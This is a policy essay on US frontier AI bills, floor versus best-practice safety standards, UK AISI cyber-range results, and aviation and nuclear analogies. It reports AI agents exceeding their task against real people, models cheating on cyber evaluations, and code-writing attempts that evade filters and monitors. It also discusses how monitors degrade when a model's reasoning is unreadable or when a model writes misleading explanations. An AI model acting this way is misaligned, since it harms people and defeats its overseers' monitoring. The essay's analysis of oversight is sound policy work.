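In August, after the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and wanted a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A requirement to keep a model inside its test environment could be a floor standard that an inspector can check without estimating benefits.

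On November 19, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The update keeps the licensed verifiers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford found that it has no binding federal safety standards. If they are right, it drops the part of the July bill that could most easily have become a floor for every large developer.

The question for verifiers also seems to have changed. Daniel King describes it as whether a framework is "adequate for reducing catastrophic risk", which leaves out benefits. That would be an improvement, because Model A could no longer pass merely by being valuable. But cutting Model A's risk from 5% to 4.9% also reduces catastrophic risk, so verifiers would still need to know how much reduction is adequate. The July definition answered this poorly, and removing it without a replacement would leave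 each verifier to decide.

### The SAFE AI Act

The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. According to Jacobs's office, the bill would create federal safety requirements for frontier AI, along with safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties. Maloy emphasises that outsiders would check the companies' work.

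Its main difference from the revised FRONTIER Act is that government would set the safety standards. Jacobs argues that Americans' safety should not depend on "a company's promise". This supports standards that a company cannot weaken by rewriting its own framework, but it doesn't show how officials would decide how strict to make them. They could base the standards on the harm to be prevented, or study the leading companies' practices and require every company to copy them. Beyer says the sponsors are still taking advice on the text, so they have time to specify which.

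The outline also includes emergency authority over models that pose what Jacobs calls "a serious and immediate danger". "Immediate" would be a better trigger than the July FRONTIER Act's "present or impending catastrophic risk" because it more clearly means the danger is close. States could adopt stronger protections, and Maloy wants Utah and other states to be able to write their own.

A third bill, the MONITOR Act, would require a licence before a model's release. An official would have to approve the model before it reached the market, whereas an emergency power leaves a model on the market until an official finds it too dangerous. A licensing agency would still need a standard for approval.

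### Anthropic's two proposals

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations to governments. The recommendations would cover developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would publish a risk report every six months and test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report and publish its own view, including any disagreement about the level of risk.

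Anthropic argued that there should ultimately be a way to block dangerous models. One of several options it offered would let an agency act if a developer had not completed the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the developer or evaluator found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

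The last of those triggers is a floor standard, because it depends on the harm and makes no allowance for a model's benefits or for careless rivals. However, one suggested limit on the agency's power would stop it from acting on its own risk assessment. If government testers found a danger that the developer and the evaluator had both missed, the agency could not act on it. The developer would also have a reason to avoid the word "significant" in its own report.

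#### The leaked draft

On October 16, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

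Critics objected to almost every part of this:

- **The court's instructions are one-sided.** Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.
- **Evaluators could certify themselves.** Bullock expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.
- **States would lose power too.** The draft would override the three state safety laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now.
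- **The rules could not tighten without Congress.** The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

Some of this contradicts Anthropic's own advice from June. Anthropic suggested licensing or rating evaluators to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. It also argued that Congress should override state laws only after creating a federal system at least as strong as the strongest measures in its June framework, and that state claims should otherwise survive. But that framework had already listed a requirement to go to court as one possible safeguard against overreach.

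Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms. Hashim also says the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

#### The worry about overreach

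Anthropic has reason to fear a power that officials could abuse. Hashim opposes the draft, but he describes the company as the target of "a capricious executive branch". An official could use a vague safety law to punish a company that criticised the government, or to help its competitor. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer that earned $50 million a day from a model could lose $2.25 billion during a 45-day provisional order, more than twice the property damage needed for a catastrophe under the bill. The developer could lose this money before any court had considered whether the order was justified.

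Requiring a court order first would prevent much of this, but the model would keep running while lawyers argued. If it were helping someone release a pathogen, even a week could be too long. A wrongful suspension would do mostly financial harm and a court could end it, whereas deaths from an attack are irreversible. This is a strong reason to let officials act first in a real emergency, provided they must quickly justify their decision.

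Anthropic's June framework proposed a reasonable compromise in which the agency could respond to imminent catastrophic risk with a restriction that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. ARI's blueprint works similarly, with a limit of 72 hours. The June framework also proposed holding equally capable models to the same standards, which would make it harder to single out one company. Adding early court review and equal treatment to the FRONTIER Act would address most fears of abuse without adopting the leaked draft's one-sided test.

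### The Senate and OpenAI

In Senate talks involving Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, negotiators considered a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Courts or regulators applying that duty could treat industry practice as evidence of reasonable care but not as the final test, as the court did in *The T.J. Hooper*.

Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a separate framework on catastrophic AI risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on the same day a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Easier lawsuits would give companies more reason to be careful, but courts would usually set the standard only after someone had been hurt.

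OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* proposes that Congress build on the three state laws and on the tests that companies already run with the federal government before releasing models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's most important requirements, including its tests for severe risks and its outside audits, depend on methods that do not exist yet. The same objection applies to the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, who would have to propose such methods before they could get a licence. A floor based on conduct, such as a rule against giving an untested model access to the internet, could take effect while researchers develop those methods.

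### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What sets the level | Who judges it | What can stop a model | May states go further? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | "Acceptable" mitigation of catastrophic risk | Licensed verifiers | A court injunction against violations | Not on model development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Minimum rules for frameworks, and benefits that outweigh the risk | The Under Secretary and licensed verifiers | An emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce | Not on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports, but perhaps on release bans |
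| SAFE AI Act, November outline | Federal safety requirements | Government, with outside checks | Emergency authority over immediate dangers | Yes |
| Anthropic's framework, June | No "significant" risk of catastrophe after safeguards | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency or a court, depending on the option chosen | Yes, unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework |
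| Anthropic's leaked draft, October | No imminent catastrophic risk | A federal court | A court order | Not on frontier safety, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

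## Which approach keeps up with fast-moving capabilities

Any of these proposals could be out of date a year after Congress passes it. A rule might aim to stop models from helping criminals take over a hospital's computers, and test for this by requiring that a model fail to carry out a particular simulated attack. The aim could stay relevant for decades even if the test is outdated within months. How well a rule keeps up therefore depends on whether its aim or its test goes out of date, who can change them, and how quickly.

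Hacking is a good case for comparing the two kinds of standard on these points, because models have kept passing the increasingly hard tests that Britain's AISI has built.

### How long the cyber tests lasted

AISI builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The same model failed on Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems.

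| 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts |
| April 30 | AISI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has completed it too |
| May 13 | A newer version of Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 |
| September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which goes on to complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in all 11 finished runs |
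| November 10–13 | GPT-6.2 Astra completes Zero Energy in all 12 runs |
| December 1 | AISI publishes the Zero Energy results |

The date of the GPT-5.5 report comes from Digital Today, and the date of the Cooling Tower result comes from Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

AISI spent five months building and securing the Zero Energy cyber range with the security firm SpecterOps and, unlike in its earlier ranges, planted no way in. AISI's chief executive wrote that he had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's median run cost $429. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra, released roughly two months later, was $168, about 60% less.

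AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes limits to this result. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the range had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, and an outside test in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found a large jump between the two generations. Success at attacking real software and hardware rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, so the test can still measure some further improvement.

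### Floor standards: lasting aims, short-lived tests

A limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack will mean the same thing in 2030 as it does now. A floor that specifies an attacker can even tighten without being rewritten. The thief in the EU's code of practice, for instance, has up to €1 million to spend. If regulators ask what that budget buys today, developers have to improve their security as attacks get cheaper. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 runs against Zero Energy, while GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't complete one. The thief would still need a model without working safeguards, and the 6,000th run would add much less than the first.

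The tests for a floor age much faster, and they do so in several ways.

A capability test can become too easy as models improve. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures hacking tasks by how long a human expert would take, and estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat that trend as well. Both models almost always complete the longest tasks in the set, which take an expert up to 12 hours. AISI can still measure them only because it limits how much text a model may process on each task, so its estimates understate what the models can do.

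A model can also pass a test without having the skill it measures, by finding an unintended shortcut. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating produces scores that overstate a model's hacking ability, so testers may have to fix a test even when it is still hard enough.

A rule that requires one test before each release could also miss a large jump in capability because the test comes at the wrong time. The April and May results for Mythos Preview came from two versions of the same model, and AISI warns that large jumps don't always require a new release. Developers may not anticipate these jumps either, because hacking skill increasingly arises as a by-product of general progress in coding and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

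An outdated test of safeguards does more damage than an outdated test of capabilities, because it makes a weak defence look strong. In February AISI published an automated technique for getting past the best-defended systems. A filter that had stopped every attack known in January could still get a perfect score on a January test but fail against the new method. By contrast, if a law requires strict safeguards for any model that completes The Last Ones, the test still works as a trigger after every leading model has passed it, although officials can't use it to identify which of those models need even stricter safeguards. A regulator with limited staff should therefore replace its safeguard tests first.

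### Best practice: it renews itself at the developers' pace

A rule that requires developers to match the leaders' practices doesn't need amending when a leader adopts a better safeguard. This works well if safeguards improve as fast as models do, but this year some did not. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) found that capability progress had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk" and that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. A best-practice rule would have required every company to match practices that were falling behind capabilities.

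The leaders can also weaken their practices, as several did with their promises to pause. A practice can also become less effective even if companies carry it out as before. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), on how to tell what an AI system is doing, warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Suppose the best company's monitor catches 95 of every 100 unauthorised actions by today's models, but only 60 by the next generation, which is harder to read. Companies that match the leader would still meet a best-practice standard, although they would miss 40 actions per 100 instead of 5. A floor that allowed no more than 10 missed actions per 100 would reveal the problem as soon as someone repeated the test.

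Outdated tests are also a problem for best-practice standards, because comparing companies requires a test. If eight developers all stop 99% of last year's attacks, a regulator cannot tell which of them would stop this year's attacks.

A best-practice standard sometimes needs officials to update it. A law that refers only to "leading practice" changes whenever the leading companies change what they do, but companies may disagree about what it requires. If an agency publishes a list of practices to settle the matter, the list will go out of date unless officials revise it. AISI hopes the practices it develops with companies could later inform formal technical standards, and says it doesn't seek to impose requirements itself. A practice could therefore take a long time to become an obligation.

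### Starting with principles and adding rules later

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles and adding specific rules as best practices emerge. One principle they suggest is that developers reduce risk "to an acceptable level", which is a floor standard. Under this approach, a legislature would set the aim early and leave most of the tests open until people knew how to write good ones.

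Schuett and colleagues give an example of a safety method that early rules could have made mandatory. For several years, developers taught models to refuse harmful requests mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Later research suggested that changing how a model represents harmful behaviour internally may work better. A rule requiring the older method would have given companies little reason to look for the newer one. Schuett and colleagues recommend that standards bodies set objectives instead, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks.

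The proposal rests on seven assumptions, and they accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if any of them is wrong.

| Assumption | What 2025 and 2026 suggest |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | The cyber results strongly support this |
| Many safety practices are still new | True, and some already lag behind the models |
| Developers are best placed to invent safeguards | Mostly true, though outsiders find many of the flaws |
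| Developers' incentives differ from the public's | Several companies weakened promises, and some pointed to competitors |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | AISI now has the expertise, but companies control its access |
| Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules | Almost untested, since few regulators have had to judge |
| Large developers can cope with uncertain rules | Plausible for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars |

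Risks changed quickly in 2026 and many safety practices were new, which strengthened the case against detailed rules. But the proposed alternative also needs a capable regulator and close oversight, and those have been much slower to develop.

Britain comes closest to having a capable regulator. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released and with drawing top technical staff into government on lower pay. But AISI can't legally compel companies to share their models, so it depends on their goodwill. Incidents during testing can also delay even a skilled tester. In August, AISI reported that AI agents in a cyber test had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*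 (2026) explains that it paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. It resumed most testing around the end of September, the month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

Schuett and colleagues suggested that some regulators might oversee developers by working permanently in their offices. Outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI only this autumn, but they are not regulators, and the companies set their terms. The United States also lacks the principle, since neither California nor New York kept its proposed ban on unreasonably risky releases. The EU has both the principle and a regulator with real powers, but those powers are only a few months old.

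Leaving specific rules until later works if regulators learn faster than the technology changes. If a good test takes five months to build and models beat it on first use, the knowledge needed for specific rules may keep going out of date. Schuett and colleagues mention that American nuclear regulation largely went the other way, starting with concrete rules from in-house experts and adopting a more principle-based approach afterwards. In AI, rules about procedure are probably the best ones to start with. For example, a rule that developers must repeat tests whenever training substantially improves a model can remain sensible as capabilities change.

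In their Carnegie study of California's law, Ziosi et al. describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad policies if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. California has chosen to collect more evidence first, though they say the state needs stronger capacity to evaluate it. The dilemma is worse when rules are hard to change. A poor test does far more harm if only Congress can replace it than if an official can do so in three weeks.

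### A 180-day rulemaking against the timeline

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would require the Under Secretary to review her minimum requirements at least once a year after the first 180-day rulemaking.

Suppose the bill had become law on April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the Under Secretary had based her cyber requirements on The Last Ones. Counting a capability step each time a model first becomes able to complete a range that no earlier model had completed, the timeline would have gone like this:

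1. Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones in April, as officials start drafting.
2. On day 36, AISI reports that a newer version has completed Cooling Tower.
3. On day 147, OpenAI confirms that GPT-6 Astra, the first model to complete Zero Energy, has reached its Critical threshold for hacking. It releases the model the same month.
4. On day 180, October 4, the requirements are due.

Two steps would have passed before the rule existed. At the same pace, about four more would pass before the first annual review in October 2027. Six months is also within the range AISI measured for how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. A rule about a new ability could therefore arrive around the same time as the first open-weight model with that ability.

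Three ranges make a small sample, and the number of steps depends partly on how far apart AISI spaced them. Task lengths give a smoother measure. If officials choose a test that matches the best model on the day they start, this is how much longer the tasks would be that later models could handle:

| Time since officials chose the test | If task length doubles every 8 months | If it doubles every 4.7 months |
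|---|---|---|
| 180 days, when the first rule is due | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| A further year, when the first review is due | 4.7 times | 14 times |
| A further 180 days, if a rewrite takes as long as the original | 7.9 times | 34 times |

On the faster trend, a model that could handle one-hour tasks at the start would handle 34-hour tasks by the last row, nearly three times the longest task in AISI's set. AISI cautions that its trend line is not a forecast, and progress could slow. But the newest models it had tested by May were above the line.

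The Under Secretary could finish before the 180-day deadline, and she could update the rule between reviews. She would normally have to publish a draft and take comments each time. Federal law lets an agency skip that step for good cause, although courts read the exception narrowly.

### What the bills let officials change

The FRONTIER Act has faster mechanisms than its rulemaking, and some of them deal with exactly this problem.

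| What can change | Who changes it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirements for frameworks | Under Secretary | Within 180 days at first, then a yearly review |
| Thresholds that decide who is covered | Under Secretary, who may only raise them | A review at least every two years, and no effect until 180 days after publication |
| Methods for testing a developer | The licensed verifier | Whenever technology changes, under a plan the Under Secretary has approved |
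| A finding that a developer's safeguards are good enough | The licensed verifier | A new report within seven days of deciding that the finding no longer holds |
| Permission to keep using a model | Secretary of Commerce | As soon as the developer receives an emergency order |

The rules for verifiers are the most adaptable part. To get a licence, a verifier must explain how its tests will keep pace with new models. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete. A verifier that still used The Last Ones as its hardest cyber test could lose its licence today, because that range can no longer distinguish a model that beats weak networks from one that beats strong ones. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a safety incident.

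If a verifier decides that a new ability has made its last report out of date, it has seven days to tell the government and the developer. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the verifier has seven more to judge the response. Both documents must reach the government within 21 days after the developer receives the report. The whole process takes about four weeks, and AISI would have recorded at most one of this year's steps in capability in that time.

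The bill has three weaknesses. First, only the richest developers need a verifier, so everyone else depends on the slow rulemaking. Second, the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke a verifier's licence if only two or three verifiers exist, since the developer would have to find another. Third, the bill defines a "substantial modification" of a model as a significant change in how the developer deploys it, such as adding a feature or publishing the weights. Further training that makes a model much better at hacking might not count, even though that is roughly what happened to Mythos Preview between April and May. The verifier's seven-day duty covers new abilities, but a smaller developer might not have to publish a new report on the model. The Under Secretary could try to close this gap in the criteria for substantial modifications, which the bill already requires, but adding "or what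 the model can do" to the definition would be safer.

The bill's coverage thresholds can be raised but not lowered. The sponsors' reason is that as computing gets cheaper, more small companies will train models with over 10²⁶ operations, and some of those models will be harmless by then. But better methods also let developers reach a given ability with less computation. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, so it would fall outside the law while being just as dangerous. The bill tells the Under Secretary to set thresholds that capture the models posing catastrophic risk and to consider gains in efficiency, but it does not let her lower the thresholds. Congress should let her move them in both directions, or let her cover a smaller model when tests show that it is dangerous.

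An outdated test could also hinder emergency orders. If the Secretary has published methods relevant to the danger, he must apply them before finding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. He doesn't have to accept the result, but the developer could cite a reassuring score in court. Giving each published method an expiry date would reduce this problem.

Anthropic's leaked draft is far more rigid, because it gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards. Evaluators could improve their own tests, but no official could require them to. Hashim calls this rigidity "indefensible" for a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, thinks AI might be fully able to improve itself next year. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argues that a law that displaces state rules should at least be able to evolve. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, still had not passed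 in early December, and by then a model had beaten AISI's hardest range. Congress is too slow to be in charge of updating the tests.

### Broad discretion and arbitrary use

Anthropic's draft looks more reasonable as a defence against officials who would abuse their power. The proposal by Schuett and colleagues needs regulators to have "considerable flexibility and discretion", and an official who can quickly change a test can also change it to hurt a company she dislikes. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone.

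The risk of abuse depends on what the official can change. If she can redefine acceptable risk, she can make any model illegal. If she can decide case by case whether a company may operate, she can single out a critic. She has less room for abuse if she can only choose tests that apply to every model of similar ability, because a harsh test would also burden the companies she favours. But when one company's models are well ahead at hacking, a new hacking test might affect only that company, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the official was being careful or vindictive.

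Congress could therefore set the goal in the statute, including the maximum acceptable risk, and give the regulator wide freedom to decide the tests. For example, the regulator could introduce an interim test on 14 days' notice if it published its reasons and applied the test to every model of similar ability. The test would lapse after 180 days unless the regulator confirmed it through an ordinary rulemaking, which could be challenged in court. On the April timeline, such a test for Cooling Tower could have been in force by the end of May. A biased official could do damage for six months at most before having to defend the test in public.

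Officials denied this power could still improvise. The White House considered reviewing models after Mythos, and later set its December 31 deadline for hiring auditors, when none of these bills was in force. A statute that said who could change a test, how, and for how long would give companies more protection against such demands.

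## How each approach handles new kinds of AI system

Even an official who can replace a test in two weeks must first notice that it no longer applies. Most frontier AI rules assume a large, general-purpose model that one company trains, tests in isolation and then releases. A new design can break any of those assumptions. A law that covers only models above a certain training size does not cover a small model that can design viruses. A law that requires developers to read their models' reasoning forbids a model that reasons without words, even if other safeguards make it safe. A law that allows any model that passes tests on its own also allows a thousand copies of it to work together, although nobody has tested them as a group.

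Aviation and nuclear regulators have dealt with unfamiliar designs for decades, with mixed results.

### The Boeing 787's batteries

When an aircraft has a novel feature that existing US rules do not adequately cover, the Federal Aviation Administration writes *special conditions*, extra requirements for that model alone. These must provide the same level of safety as the existing rules, so they extend the floor to a design that the rules' writers did not foresee.

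In September 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries in its new 787. The FAA's main battery rules dated from 1965, with additions from the 1970s after fires in nickel-cadmium batteries. Some lithium-ion batteries contain flammable liquid. Older types do not, so the agency had never applied its rule on flammable fluids to the batteries of large airliners. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) set nine requirements for the 787. One required Boeing to rule out *thermal runaway*, a self-sustaining rise in temperature or pressure.

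This was a sensible floor standard. It specified which failure Boeing had to prevent, let the company choose the method, and would not have loosened if a competitor had built worse batteries.

On January 7, 2013, cleaners found smoke in a 787 parked in Boston. One cell of a battery had short-circuited internally, overheated and made the cells next to it overheat too. Nine days later a battery failed on another 787 in flight, and the crew made an emergency landing in Japan. The FAA grounded the aircraft and foreign regulators followed (Los Angeles Times, 2014). Flights did not resume until late April, and according to AIN (2014), Japanese investigators never established what caused the second failure.

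The battery had passed because Boeing and the FAA misunderstood how it could fail. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), both had believed that only overcharging could cause thermal runaway. In November 2006 the battery's manufacturer drove a nail into one cell to create a short circuit. The cell smoked, but its neighbours survived. Partly because of this result, Boeing left internal short circuits out of its certification tests, and the FAA approved the plan.

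But the manufacturer had tested the battery at a mild temperature and without the electrical connections it would have in an aircraft. In 2014 the NTSB drove a nail into an unconnected battery at 70°C, the top of its operating range, and thermal runaway spread to every cell. In another test, at a normal temperature and with a ground wire like the aircraft's, runaway stayed in one cell but electrical arcing melted part of the case. Each test reproduced only some of the damage from Boston.

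The floor standard was adequate, but there was inadequate evidence that Boeing had met it. The NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* blames Boeing for the design flaw and the FAA for missing it.

A best-practice standard based on aviation alone would probably have missed the problem too. The industry's 2008 standard for these batteries, from a committee that included Boeing and its suppliers, did not cover everything about how a battery connects to an aircraft. Yet researchers on government programmes for electric cars had shown by 2000 that a short circuit in one cell could spread to others. The NTSB recommended that the FAA consult independent experts from outside aviation early in any project with new technology, because manufacturers settle their designs years before they finish testing them.

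An AI regulator could write special conditions for one unusual model much faster than a legislature could amend a law. But the FAA took three years to finalize special conditions for one aircraft after Boeing first approached the agency. That delay was tolerable for an aircraft that was not approved until 2011, but a frontier AI company would have replaced its model many times over the same period.

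### Rules for any kind of reactor

Special conditions suit a new feature in an otherwise familiar machine, but if most of the machine is new, a regulator may need rules that aren't based on the old design.

According to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), America's older nuclear rules largely assume big reactors cooled by ordinary water, and many newer designs do not fit them. In 2019 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write rules that would suit any technology. The resulting rules, called Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026. They are optional, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

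Part 53 mostly specifies what a plant must achieve. Under section 53.210, a company must analyse a set of serious accidents and show that a person at the boundary of the plant's exclusion area would receive no more than 25 rem of radiation in any two hours. The NRC calls this a reference value for judging designs and does not consider it an acceptable dose for the public. For other events, from ordinary faults to very unlikely accidents, the company proposes its own measures of risk and its own targets (K&L Gates, 2026). It may not rely on a single safeguard for these events, however robust, because its analysis might be wrong.

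The NRC must find those targets acceptable, but the regulation gives no number for them (eCFR, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, 2026). A company with an unfamiliar reactor can therefore make its own case, but how strict the floor is depends partly on the officials who judge that case.

Part 53 has little track record yet. In November the NRC approved construction of a gas-cooled plant in Texas, its third permit for an advanced reactor this year. However, Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026) describes a review that used a separate technology-inclusive method and took 18 months, so the review began before Part 53 took effect.

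The rules are also still changing. The NRC took seven years to write Part 53, its technology-neutral rules, and amended them within months. The amendment, made in October, lets companies reuse evidence from demonstration reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorised, if they account for any changes since. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposes a wider overhaul that would amend Part 53 again.

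### How a safety case works

In both industries, a company with a new design has to explain why its evidence applies to a machine that nobody has operated before. A safety case sets out that explanation so that others can challenge it. Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and the armed forces now use them too.

Take the earlier example of a 1 in 10,000 yearly limit on mass-casualty attacks, with ten serious attempts a year that would each have a 1 in 100 chance of success with the model's full help. This time the model keeps learning from its customers' documents after release, so a test before release says little about what it will do a month later. The company might argue:

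1. A filter on what the model learns stops nine in ten attempts to teach it to help with a weapon. The evidence is a trial with expert attackers.
2. A monitor on the model's answers catches 99 in 100 of the attempts that get past the filter. The evidence is a separate trial of the monitor.
3. The expected number of attacks per year is therefore 10 × 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000, which is just within the limit.

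A verifier should ask which attempts the company used to test the monitor. If they were ordinary requests, the result may not hold for attempts that have already beaten the filter. Someone who fools the filter by writing in code might fool the monitor the same way. If the monitor catches only half of those attempts, the answer in the last step becomes 1 in 200, 50 times the limit. The company would have to retest the monitor on attempts that had passed the filter.

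The law can cover models that keep learning without mentioning them, as long as it sets a limit and someone competent judges the argument that a model stays within it.

### Criticism of AI safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without much of the method behind it. Most AI safety cases assess whether a finished model is safe to release, and rely mainly on tests that found no danger. Aircraft engineers judge an aircraft's safety by the decisions they made throughout its design as well as by test results.

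They also criticise one template for giving no argument that connects its evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. The 787's nail test had a similar gap. Its result was accurate, but nobody had shown that a battery in an aircraft would behave like one on a bench.

The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise had partly anticipated this. Clymer and colleagues, whose framework influenced much of the later work, wrote that developers could adapt it to decisions about whether to continue training. Hilton and colleagues discussed steps developers should take before and during development. Feakins and colleagues find neither discussion detailed enough. OpenAI's September proposal to require safety documentation before a training run continues would at least have developers start making their safety argument earlier.

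Other critics doubt that safety cases help at all. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks they worsen developers' reasoning and would rather developers focused on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer could stop testing once it had one convincing case. Feakins and colleagues reply that these objections apply to badly made safety cases. A good one, they say, is built on evidence collected from the start of development, and its owners keep revising it until they retire the system.

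That reply is fair as a description of the method. But safety engineers have names for the bad kind, "paper safety" and "shelf-ware", which suggests that decades of experience have not eliminated it. AI companies have less experience and face more commercial pressure, so they will probably produce some too.

One remedy might be a *risk case*, a document arguing that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues briefly suggested reviewing one alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases intended them to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that having both would fail. In the example above, someone whose job was to argue against the company would have had a good reason to look for coded messages.

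Feakins and colleagues also recommend the British duty to make risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), even for a catastrophe so bad that its severity seems infinite. On its own, ALARP does not tell a developer when it has enough safeguards against such a catastrophe. No safeguard's cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so the developer would have to keep adding safeguards forever or stop development. A fixed limit on the probability of the catastrophe would at least give the developer a target, which is a reason to combine ALARP with a floor.

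### A model whose reasoning nobody can read

Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they act, and developers monitor that reasoning for signs of cheating or deception. A developer might get better performance from a model that reasons in strings of numbers nobody can interpret. Feakins and colleagues say managers should consider this kind of trade-off before they start development.

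Suppose the earlier monitor, which caught 95 of every 100 unauthorised actions, worked by reading the model's reasoning. The new model produces no reasoning for it to read, and a monitor that watches only the model's actions catches 80 of every 100.

The earlier floor of ten missed actions per 100 would stop the developer from using the model with that monitor. If the developer also required a person to approve risky actions, and the two safeguards together caught 92 of every 100, it could go ahead. The floor would not need a clause about reasoning. Its weakness, as with other floors, is that somebody has to measure the result. Testers could no longer read the model's reasoning to check whether it had behaved well because it recognised the test, so the safety case would need stronger evidence from other sources.

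The effect of a best-practice standard depends on its wording:

- **"Monitor your model's reasoning as the leading companies do"** would forbid the new model, even with safeguards that catch 92 actions. Or the developer might train the model to write a plausible explanation after reaching its decision. An inspector would find a company dutifully reading text that had nothing to do with how the model decided.
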